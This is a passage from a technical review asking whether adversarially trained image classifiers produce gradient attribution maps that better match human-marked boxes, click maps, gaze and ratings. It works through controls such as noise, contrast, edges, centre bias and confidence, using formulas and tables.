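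None of the comparisons tests l2 and l-infinity models on the same photographs with the same measure, so the effect of the norm cannot be isolated. Gradient maps match the boxes better after both kinds of training, so the improvement does not seem specific to l2. The box results for l-infinity training come from bird classifiers trained with small perturbation budgets, and none of the comparisons gives box scores for an ImageNet model known to have had l-infinity training at the usual 4/255. Wang and colleagues already had such a model, and scoring its maps on their 1,500 photographs would allow a direct comparison with the l2 results.

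## Comparisons with where people click, where they look and what they judge clear

Comparisons with boxes do not show whether robust models' maps fall on the parts of an object that people use to recognise it. Studies of clicks, gaze and ratings involve people more directly, but their results can disagree. People may find a map unclear even when it matches their clicks, or like a map that does not help them judge whether the classifier is right.

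### The ClickMe game

Most of the click data for ImageNet comes from an online game called ClickMe, described in *Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018). A player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object, using a brush of 14 by 14 pixels. The game reveals the same places, in patches of 21 by 21 pixels, to a neural network that classifies the object from these parts alone. A round ends when the correct class is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. The sooner the network succeeds, the more points the player gets, so players have a reason to paint the most informative part first.

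In 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, or about 2.4 maps per image. A pixel's importance is the share of players who painted it. Players nearly always chose the faces of animals, even snakes. They preferred the fronts of vehicles, and parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels.

Because a network responds to the clicks, players could have learned to mark what helps a network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues found no sign of this. The 200 most active players succeeded about as often in the first half of their rounds (53.64%) as in the second (53.61%). An earlier game, Clicktionary, paired two people instead of a person and a network. For ten images that appeared in both games, the maps from one game had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the maps from the other.

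The marked parts are also enough for recognition. Linsley and colleagues flashed partly hidden photographs at 120 people, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. Those who saw the most important 40% of the clicked region, which was only 6% of the picture, did as well as people could on this task. Another group saw the regions that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, and did not reach that level until the whole image was visible.

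People do not mark exactly the same pixels, which limits how well any attribution map can match them. To measure this limit, Linsley and colleagues slightly blurred the players' click maps and compared those of two randomly chosen players on each of 10,000 images. The average rank correlation was 0.58. When the two players had marked different images, it was still 0.18, presumably because objects, and therefore clicks, tend to be near the centre.

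One of their experiments suggests how much a box leaves out. They gave a ResNet-50 an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's response to parts of the image, and trained it to match either the click maps or boxes drawn around them. Without either kind of training, the network's internal maps reached 64% of the agreement between players. Boxes raised this to 76% and click maps to 89%, so boxes gave about half the improvement that click maps did.

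### Rank correlation between gradients and clicks

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to compare 84 networks with people. For each ImageNet validation image $n$, they took the network's input gradient $g_n$ and the average click map $h_n$, and computed Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which compares the order of the pixels in the two maps and ignores the size of the scores. They then divided the average by the agreement between people:

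$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{\rho_{\text{people}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho(g_n,h_n), \qquad \rho_{\text{people}} = 0.66 .$$

The value of 0.66 comes from splitting the players into two random halves, correlating the halves' maps, and repeating this 1,000 times.

The highest alignment was 38%, for a DenseNet-121, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. A simplified case shows how weak this is. Suppose people marked a fraction $b$ of the pixels and considered them all equally important. If $\bar u$ is the average rank of the marked pixels in the gradient, on a scale from 0 for the lowest pixel to 1 for the highest, then

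$$\rho = \sqrt{12}\,\Big(\bar u - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{b}{1-b}} .$$

With $b = 0.2$, a correlation of 0.25 means an average rank of 0.64. A random map would give 0.50 and a perfect one 0.90.

As with boxes, a map that ignores the image matches people's choices surprisingly well. Fel and colleagues compared the average of all the click maps, which is brightest in the middle, with each individual click map. Only 42 of the 84 networks had gradients that agreed with people better than this average map did.

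Among the more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network tested at 85.8%, had an alignment of 22%. But BagNet-33 had the same alignment with an accuracy of 63%, so lower accuracy, which robust models usually have, does not automatically bring better agreement with people. The trade-off also appeared with Clicktionary maps, and after Fel and colleagues shrank the ClickMe maps and gradients by factors of 4 and 16, so fine pixel noise cannot fully explain it.

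The 84 networks included 13 trained for robustness to noise or adversarial examples. Some of these came from the collection that Salman and colleagues released, which contains both l2 and l-infinity models, so it is unclear which norm their training used. Fel and colleagues give no separate average for the 13 networks and do not compare them with standard versions of the same architecture. The highest score, 38%, came from a DenseNet-121 that was apparently a standard model, so no robust network agreed with people better than it did. Adversarial training may still have raised the alignment of particular architectures, as it did in the comparisons against boxes, where it helped ResNet-50 much more than AlexNet.

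Training directly on the click maps has a large effect. Fel and colleagues added a penalty, which they call the neural harmonizer, to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\sum_i \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(h))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 .$$

$P_i$ shrinks a map to one of several resolutions, $z$ rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the values above the mean. The penalty therefore compares the regions that stand out in each map and tolerates imprecise clicks. This training raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%.

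Fel and colleagues also made maps from the same transformer by combining the attention weights of its layers, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. The correlation of these maps with the clicks hardly changed, from 0.393 before the special training to 0.38 after it. The large gain was specific to the gradient maps. Adversarial training had a similar effect on agreement with boxes, improving it for gradient maps but hardly changing it for GradCAM.

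Fel and colleagues also tested whether networks use the marked regions as people do. They showed 199 people and the networks photographs that revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels Clicktionary players considered important, and asked whether each photograph contained an animal. They then plotted accuracy against the amount revealed and compared each network's curve with the average person's. Excluding the harmonized models, networks with higher ClickMe alignment tended to have more human-like curves, with a correlation of 0.51. The correlation with Clicktionary alignment was only 0.21 and not significant, although Fel and colleagues consider Clicktionary's maps more reliable than ClickMe's. A gradient that falls where people click is therefore at best moderate evidence that the network uses those regions as people do.

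### Optimal-transport networks

A network can also be robust without adversarial training. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit how fast the output can change with the image. A function is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x)-f(z)| \leq \|x-z\|_2$$

for any two images $x$ and $z$. Suppose the sign of $f$ decides between two classes and an image has a score of 3. Changing the answer then takes a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at least 3, whatever the attack. The guarantee is thus of the l2 kind. Serrurier and colleagues impose the limit on every layer and train with the loss

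$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, m - y f(x))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of images with label $y=+1$ and $\nu$ that of images with $y=-1$. The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. The third penalises images that fall short of a margin $m$ on the correct side. Minimising this loss under the 1-Lipschitz limit is equivalent to an optimal transport problem, which looks for the cheapest way of moving the images of one class onto those of the other, with distance as the cost.

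For a function that minimises the loss exactly, they prove that the gradient at an image lies along the line to its partner in the other class. If the classes are at least $\epsilon$ apart and $m < 2\epsilon$, the point

$$x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

also lies exactly on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. Following the gradient should therefore turn the picture into something more like the other class instead of adding static. The theorem does not say that this change is confined to the object. If one class of bird usually appears on water and the other in trees, the cheapest route between them may well change the background too.

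Serrurier and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 of this kind on ImageNet and measured its alignment with ClickMe, using the code of Fel and colleagues. Its gradients matched people's click maps better than those of any other model in a comparison of over 100 networks. They also did better than those of a ResNet-50 trained with the neural harmonizer, although the optimal-transport network had never seen a click map. Serrurier and colleagues give the scores only in a plot, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The network classified 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and a version with twice as many parameters reached 70%, against 75% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

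The better agreement may come partly from a gradient that describes the network more accurately. Serrurier and colleagues measured this with μFidelity, which removes sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the resulting drop in the class score. On ImageNet, when random noise replaced the removed pixels, the gradient scored 0.240 for the optimal-transport network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. When zeros replaced them, the scores were 0.147 and 0.049. Integrated Gradients also scored higher for the optimal-transport network (0.046 against 0.022 with noise, and 0.057 against 0.023 with zeros), but GradCAM scored slightly lower (0.029 against 0.046, and 0.048 against 0.068).

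Serrurier and colleagues conclude that their networks are less prone to rely on spurious correlations. Agreement with clicks cannot establish this, because it measures plausibility and not faithfulness, and *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias in judging maps by human intuition. The result shows that a robust network can agree closely with people, but it does not isolate robustness as the cause, because the two ResNet-50s differ in their activation functions, normalisation and loss as well as in the Lipschitz limit. It is also not direct evidence about adversarial training under an l-infinity bound.

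### Gaze and visual selectivity

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, review earlier comparisons between networks and human attention, and distinguish passive from active attention in networks. Passive attention is an attribution map that researchers compute, for example from gradients, without changing how the network processes the image. Active attention consists of weights that the network itself applies to different regions. According to their review, Langlois and colleagues (2021) found that gradient-based maps are better than active attention at predicting which parts of an image people pick out. Other studies in the review found only partial overlap between passive maps and human attention. These findings support using gradients to compare networks with people. They don't show whether adversarial training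 brings the gradients closer to human gaze, because the review cites no comparison of robust and standard classifiers.

Christian and colleagues' own experiment illustrates how hard gaze is to use as a standard. They tracked the eyes of 49 people who viewed 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. Within the same task, the correlation between two people's gaze maps averaged only about 0.25 to 0.27. When the researchers averaged the maps within each group, the correlation between the two groups' maps was 0.66, so where people look depends on what they were asked to do.

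The study compared people's gaze maps with the active attention of four captioning models. The best-aligned models reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between people, and they spread their attention widely and changed it little between tasks. Models with more concentrated attention reached only 47% to 74%. A broad map may score well because it covers many of the places where different people look. Similarly, if l-infinity training concentrates a classifier's gradient on a few pixels, its gaze score could fall even if those pixels lie on the object.

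### Sparsity, stability and ratings under an l-infinity bound

Bhusal and colleagues studied l-infinity training through both measurements of the maps and people's ratings. They used Fashion-MNIST with a small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, and ImageNette with a ResNet-18. The training budget was 0.1 for the first two datasets and 1/255 for ImageNette. For each dataset, they trained one model normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block.

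The block comes after the first stage of the network. It blurs the internal activation grids $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred grids with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1\times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Accuracy under attack rose to 67.7%, 54.3% and 12.2%, so the ImageNette model was barely robust. Bhusal and colleagues do not state the test attack's budget. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with a budget of 8/255, which would be remarkable if the test budget was really 0.1 (about 25/255).

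They motivate the smoothing with a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(\langle w,x\rangle)$. Its gradient is $H'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,w$, so between two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ the gradient changes by at most

$$\sup_s |H''(s)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

The map is stable if the function has little curvature. Adversarial training makes the output change less near each training image, but this does not guarantee that the gradient changes slowly.

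The table gives the main results, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three models classify correctly. Each cell has the values for standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. A higher Gini index means a sparser map, a lower relative output stability (ROS) means a steadier one, and a higher ROAD score means a more faithful one.

| Data and map | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
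|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 0.22 → 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 7.26 → 9.19 → 8.56 | 0.32 → 0.31 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 0.20 → 0.23 → 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 → 4.36 | 0.42 → 0.49 → 0.49 |
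| ImageNette, input gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.13 → 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 → 0.67 | 5.56 → 5.60 → 5.57 | 0.33 → 0.40 → 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every case, although only slightly on ImageNette. It also made them more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the input that left the predicted class unchanged. They compared the maps before and after using a measure of structural similarity, which fell fastest for the standard models on all three datasets. Smoothing made the adversarially trained models' maps even more stable.

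On the other measure of stability, adversarial training made every map worse. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the network's class scores $z$:

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)} .$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution map, $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the increase as a drawback of adversarial training, because the map can change noticeably while the class scores barely change.

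But the increase may partly come from the formula. The numerator divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, so a tiny change gives a large value wherever the attribution is close to zero, and a sparse map has many such pixels. The denominator is the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. ROS can therefore rise even if the map changes less than before. The structural similarity results, which are not divided by the change in scores, suggest that this happened.

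ROAD tests faithfulness by removing the pixels with the highest attribution, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measuring how far accuracy drops. Adversarial training raised the score in three of the six rows, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it by 0.01 in the two Fashion-MNIST rows. The robust maps are sparser in all six rows but clearly more faithful in only three.

Bhusal and colleagues recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw input-gradient maps from the three models for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which model had produced which map. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also saw maps of the same image side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand. The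 table gives mean ratings with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 (0.75) | 2.99 (0.93) | 3.33 (1.03) |
| Trust | 2.02 (0.82) | 3.08 (0.90) | 3.14 (1.01) |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Bhusal and colleagues report significance tests but no standardised effect sizes. Dividing the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation gives effect sizes of about 1.1 for sufficiency and 1.2 for trust for the change from standard to adversarial training, which are large by the usual conventions. Smoothing adds about 0.35 for sufficiency and only 0.06 for trust. All the differences were significant at $p < 10^{-10}$, even the 0.06-point difference in trust, so the p-values are a poor guide to how much the ratings changed.

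In their comments, raters often called the standard maps "too noisy" and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete", and some said that the adversarial maps missed structure around the object. Raters may therefore prefer a map that shows more of the object, whereas a map matches the click maps better if it emphasises the most informative part. The ratings also cover only small pictures. Fashion-MNIST shows clothing on an empty background, and raters saw no maps from ImageNette, where adversarial training had barely changed the maps' sparsity.

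Higher trust is not necessarily better either. The adversarially trained models were about ten points less accurate on clean images than the standard ones, yet their maps made people trust the classifications more. A useful explanation would raise trust when the classifier is right and lower it when it is wrong, but an average trust rating does not measure that difference.

### Whether maps help people decide

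Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help people classify images when working with an AI system. People classified ImageNet images and, in a harder task, told dog breeds apart, with both natural and adversarial images. Overall, the maps helped no more than showing people the most similar images from the training set. On the dog breeds, the maps made performance worse, and people and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

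Nguyen and colleagues also compared this performance with the automatic scores that researchers use to evaluate attribution maps, and found that the two correlated poorly. A higher automatic score for robust models is therefore weak evidence that their maps would help people catch mistakes. Testing this would mean giving some people maps from a standard model and others maps from a robust one, and comparing how often each group notices a wrong answer. Better localisation alone may help little in cases like the dog breeds, because when a classifier confuses two breeds, a map that falls neatly on the dog is consistent with either answer.

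## Other explanations for a higher overlap score, and how to test them

The gradient maps of robust models overlap the marked boxes more than those of standard models do, but this could happen even if adversarial training did not change how much the classifier relies on the object. The standard gradient may be noisier or flatter, or the robust gradient may follow edges or be concentrated near the middle of the frame. The two classifiers also differ in accuracy, confidence and smoothness. Controls can test each of these explanations. Many need only released models and existing annotations, but the box comparisons described above include few of them.

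### Noise in the standard gradient

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a map's total attribution is signal, and that a share $p$ of this signal lies in the box. The rest is noise, spread evenly over the picture. If the box covers a fraction $b$ of the image, the energy score is

$$E = qp + (1-q)\,b .$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $p = 0.7$, a map of pure noise scores 0.50 and a map that is half noise scores 0.60. These values are close to the 0.47 that Wang and colleagues measured for the gradients of a standard ResNet-50 and the 0.60 they measured for one trained under an l2 bound of 3. The two models could therefore have the same signal, with 70% of it in the box, and differ only in how much noise their gradients contain.

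If noise were the whole explanation, averaging it out would raise the standard model's score to the robust model's. SmoothGrad tests this by averaging the maps from $N$ noisy copies of an image, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. Smoothing both models' maps reduced the gap in energy from 0.13 to 0.07, or by about half.

Wang and colleagues also report a concentration score, which is higher when the attribution inside the box lies close to the map's centre of mass. Compared with plain gradients, SmoothGrad raised this score from 3.92 to 4.06 for the standard model and from 4.10 to 4.23 for the robust model, so the gap hardly changed (0.18 before smoothing and 0.17 after). Noise seems to account for part of the difference in energy but almost none of the difference in concentration.

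They give one SmoothGrad result per model, but the result depends on how much noise the method adds. Too little noise leaves static in the map, and too much blurs the object. A stricter control would be to try several noise levels for each model, choose the best on held-out images, and compare the models at those levels. The kind of averaging also affects the score. Adversarial Gradient Integration, which sums gradients along the path that an attack takes through pixel space, had an energy score of 0.48 on the standard model, compared with 0.55 for SmoothGrad.

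The noise explanation also predicts little or no gain for methods that do not carry the gradient back to the pixels. The near-constant GradCAM scores and most of the perturbation-based scores fit this prediction.

### Sparser maps and steeper contrast

The energy score can rise even when the same pixels rank highest. In the table's example, the box covers 40% of a photograph's pixels, and the pixels are sorted into fifths by attribution. Both maps rank the pixels identically, but the attribution values in the second map fall faster from the top.

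| Pixels, by rank | Share inside the box | Average attribution, flat map | Average attribution, steep map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fifth | 60% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Next fifth | 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Middle fifth | 40% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Next fifth | 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Energy in the box | | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The difference of 0.11 is nearly as large as the 0.13 difference between the standard and robust gradients, so greater contrast alone could produce most of the reported gain in energy.

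Selecting the same number of pixels from both maps removes this effect from F1 and IoU. For the energy score, a researcher could give the standard map's highest pixel the robust map's highest value, its second-highest pixel the second-highest value, and so on. The two maps would then have the same Gini index and contrast, and their energy scores could differ only because they rank the pixels differently. Wang and colleagues did not match the maps this way.

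The pointing game is a partial substitute. It depends only on where the map's maximum lies, so a contrast change that preserves the order of the pixel values can't affect it. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, robust training raised the pointing score of the ResNet-50's gradient from 64.5% to 86.2%, so it moved the maximum onto the object in many photographs. Such a contrast change can't explain that rise, though it may still inflate the energy scores.

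Sparsity is a more plausible alternative explanation for a higher overlap score after l-infinity training than after l2 training, because Lunk and colleagues found that only l-infinity training makes gradients sparser. The energy scores come from an l2 model, and these comparisons include none for l-infinity models.

### Edges

Photographers usually focus on the subject and often blur the background, so objects tend to have sharper outlines and more visible texture than their surroundings. A map that traced every edge would therefore overlap well with the box marked around the object, whatever the classifier had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) points out that the output of a plain edge detector can look much like a saliency map.

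An edge map needs no classifier. A simple version scores each pixel by how quickly the brightness $x$ changes around it, horizontally and vertically:

$$s_i = \sqrt{(\partial_h x_i)^2 + (\partial_v x_i)^2}.$$

The control is to score an edge detector's map against the same boxes as the two models' gradients. If the edge map reached a pointing score of 80%, for example, the robust gradient's 86.2% would be only weak evidence about the classifier, and the standard gradient's 64.5% would be worse than the score of a map that ignores the classifier. Neither Nourelahi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include an edge detector in their results. This is a serious gap, because the theories of robust gradients more readily predict a cleaner picture of the whole image than a map of the object.

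Integrated Gradients needs a different control because its scores also depend on how much each pixel differs from a baseline image. Wang and colleagues found that, in photographs of dogs, more of the dog's pixels received attribution when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and the background received more when the baseline matched the dog. Some of the overlap therefore comes from the object's brightness. Measuring the overlap of a map made only from the difference between each pixel and the baseline, $|x_i - x'_i|$, would show how much.

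Another approach uses the fact that an edge detector gives the same map whichever class a researcher asks about. The grid pointing game joins photographs of different classes into a grid, usually two by two, computes the map for one class, and measures the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's photograph. Write $L_k$ for the share on photograph $k$. A map that ignores the class has the same four shares each time, and they add up to 1, so its average score over the four classes is

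$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

An edge detector cannot score well on the grid test, however sharp the objects are, and neither can a map that favours the centre. If robust gradients scored higher than standard ones on these grids, edges would not be the reason. However, the test does not distinguish an object from its background. A map that highlighted the water around a duck would get full marks, because the water is in the duck's photograph. The grid test can therefore supplement the boxes but not replace them.

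### Objects in the centre

Choe and colleagues found that a centred blob localises the object in 52.5% of ImageNet photographs, so any training method that pushed attribution towards the middle would raise the overlap score. A bias towards the middle is plausible in a convolutional network because border pixels feed into fewer of its internal units than central pixels do. Noise could hide this bias in the gradient of a model with standard training, and adversarial training could reveal it by removing the noise.

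Nourelahi and colleagues exclude boxes that cover more than half of the picture, citing the blob's score as a reason. A fixed central box can still score well after this exclusion. If two boxes have the same centre and shape, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger one. A central box that covers a quarter of the picture therefore has an IoU of at least 0.5 with any object box of the same centre and shape that covers between an eighth and a half of the picture. They do not report how a blob scores on their own photographs. The robust ResNet-50's gradient has a localisation accuracy of 54.1%, close to the blob's 52.5%, but the two figures come from different sets of images, so they do not show whether the gradient locates objects better than the blob does.

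Scoring a blob on the same photographs would give the baseline. A better control would score each map against its own box and also against the box from another, randomly chosen photograph:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big[S\big(s^{(n)},B^{(n)}\big) - S\big(s^{(n)},B^{(m)}\big)\Big], \qquad m \neq n \text{ at random},$$

where $S$ is any overlap score. If robust training only moved attribution towards the centre, both terms would rise by roughly the same amount and the excess would stay where it was. Linsley and colleagues made this kind of comparison for people's click maps. The same calculation for robust and standard gradients would need no new annotations.

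### Image selection, accuracy and confidence

Testing only on photographs that both models classify correctly keeps classification errors out of the comparison. But this mostly removes photographs that the robust model gets wrong, which leaves a set that favors the robust model.

Nourelahi and colleagues also scored random photographs. The table gives the robust gradient's lead over the standard gradient on both sets, in percentage points.

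| Architecture | Pointing game, both models correct | Pointing game, random photographs | Localisation accuracy, both models correct | Localisation accuracy, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 15.7 |
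| Average | 11.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

On random photographs, the robust models' average lead is a fifth smaller in the pointing game and about a third smaller in localisation accuracy. The lead remains positive in every row, so the selection of images accounts for only part of it. The selection matters a good deal for architectures with a small lead, such as AlexNet.

A less accurate classifier may also have a better-looking gradient for some reason unrelated to robustness. Among the standard models, the two most accurate, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, have the lowest pointing scores for the gradient, which gives this idea some support. But among the robust models, the most accurate, DenseNet-161 (66.1% accuracy), has a pointing score of 86.0%, higher than the 79.9% of the least accurate, AlexNet (39.8% accuracy).

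The AdvProp networks, trained on both clean and attacked images, are a more direct control. They are as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, and their average confidence in the answer is 0.90 to 0.91, against 0.89 for the standard network and 0.56 for the robust one. Localisation accuracy is 36.5% for the standard gradient, 48.9% and 44.9% for the two AdvProp gradients, and 54.1% for the robust one. On random photographs, the figures in the same order are 35.6%, 45.0%, 42.4% and 46.3%. The AdvProp networks therefore show between about half and nine tenths of the robust network's gain in localisation accuracy, while matching the standard network's accuracy and confidence.

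Under attack, the same networks classified 69.0% and 73.6% of images correctly, about twice as many as the robust ResNet-50 (36.1%), yet their gradients overlap the boxes less. If these accuracies reflect true robustness, overlap does not simply rise with robustness. But they are surprisingly high for networks trained partly on clean images, and the attack may have missed perturbations that would cause errors.

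Confidence is unlikely to affect where a gradient map peaks. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $f_c$ its score before conversion into probabilities, then

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j).$$

As the network becomes more confident, the probability $p_j$ of every rival class shrinks, and so does the gradient. If all these probabilities shrink by the same factor, only the map's scale changes. Attribution can move from one pixel to another only if the rivals' probabilities change relative to each other.

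Confidence matters much more for two popular tests of faithfulness, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and averages the class probability that remains, so a low score is good. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a high score is good. For RISE maps on the ResNet-50, robust training lowered the insertion score from 0.819 to 0.469 and the deletion score from 0.108 to 0.050, so the maps look much worse on one test and twice as good on the other. RISE's pointing score barely changed. Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score, and advise against using either test on models whose confidence differs. Dividing the insertion scores by average confidence gives roughly 0.92 before robust training and 0.84 after, which removes most of the apparent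 loss.

### Other ways of smoothing a classifier

Adversarial training makes a classifier's output change more slowly with its input, and other methods do this without any attack. If they gave the same gain in overlap, smoothness would be the likely cause. A linear classifier with the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ shows why the simplest of them, training on images with random noise, acts on the gradient. For Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared error is exactly

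$$\mathbb{E}\big(\langle w,x+u\rangle - y\big)^2 = \big(\langle w,x\rangle - y\big)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The noise adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which here is $w$. Srinivas and colleagues explain that penalising the gradient of a deep network is also equivalent to training it with infinitely many samples of noise, in the limit of small noise. They tested gradient penalties, training with noise, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, but compared the gradients with those of an image generator, not with objects people had marked.

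Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier $f$ with its average over noisy copies of the image,

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x+u),$$

which comes with a guarantee that the answer stays the same within a certain l2 distance. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They then changed photographs step by step to raise the score of another class, up to an l2 distance of 40. The results resembled the new class, much as they do for adversarially trained networks, whereas a standard network produced only grainy versions of the original. With more noise in the smoothing, the procedure tended to paint a single object. With less, it scattered features of the class around the picture.

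This is good evidence that recognisable gradients do not depend on adversarial training, but it consists of generated pictures that Kaur and colleagues judged by eye. Some were incoherent, such as a picture of a solar dish that contained several overlapping dishes. The researchers did not score any attribution maps against marked objects.

Their method averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, which gives a SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. Unlike a standard model, that network had also trained on noisy images. Scoring a standard network and a noise-trained one, each with the plain gradient and with SmoothGrad, would separate the effect of noise training from the effect of averaging. If the noise-trained network matched the boxes as well as an adversarially trained one, the gain would not require adversarial training.

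A classifier can also learn aligned gradients directly. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the gradient of every class score with a target $g(x,c)$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{c}\left(1 - \frac{\langle \nabla f_c(x),\, g(x,c)\rangle}{\|\nabla f_c(x)\|_2\,\|g(x,c)\|_2}\right).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Training used no perturbed images and rewarded gradients only for pointing in the target direction, not for being short. In the simplest versions, the target was $g(x,c) = r_c - x$, which points from the image to a representative $r_c$ of the class. The representative could be an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all the class's training images, or the one most similar to $x$. A more principled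 version took its targets from a diffusion model.

The resulting classifiers withstood attacks far better than standard ones, and in some settings about as well as adversarially trained ones. Adding the term to adversarial training methods improved robustness further, by up to 2.24% against attacks of the kinds used in training and up to 5.25% against others. Aligned gradients can therefore produce robustness as well as result from it, so a correlation between robustness and clear maps cannot show that robustness causes the clear maps.

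Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by looking at how a large attack changes an image. Their classifiers would make a useful control for overlap, because the simple targets contain no information about where the object is. For a duck on a pond, the target $r_c - x$ is generally non-zero over the water as well as the duck. If the gradients of such a classifier were still concentrated on the duck, neither annotations nor attacks could explain the overlap.

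The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' bird classifiers and Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks. The 1-Lipschitz networks had no adversarial training, but the bird classifiers' training also used perturbed images. Both results suggest that smoothness or alignment can improve an attribution map without the full robustness that adversarial training gives.

### Steadier maps are not always better located

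Robust models tend to have steadier maps, which change less when someone adds noise to the image. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that the maps are also more accurate. A one-layer network with the output $\max(0,\langle w,x\rangle)$ shows why the two can come apart. Its gradient is either $w$ or zero and jumps from one to the other at the boundary where $\langle w,x\rangle = 0$. After smoothing with Gaussian noise, the gradient becomes

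$$\nabla \hat f_\sigma(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,x\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right) w ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Between two images $x$ and $x'$, this gradient changes by at most $\|w\|_2\|x-x'\|_2/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, so more noise makes it steadier. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound by a different route, and found the same trend in a ResNet-50 on 500 images. But the smoothed gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The map becomes steadier while the attribution stays on exactly the same pixels.

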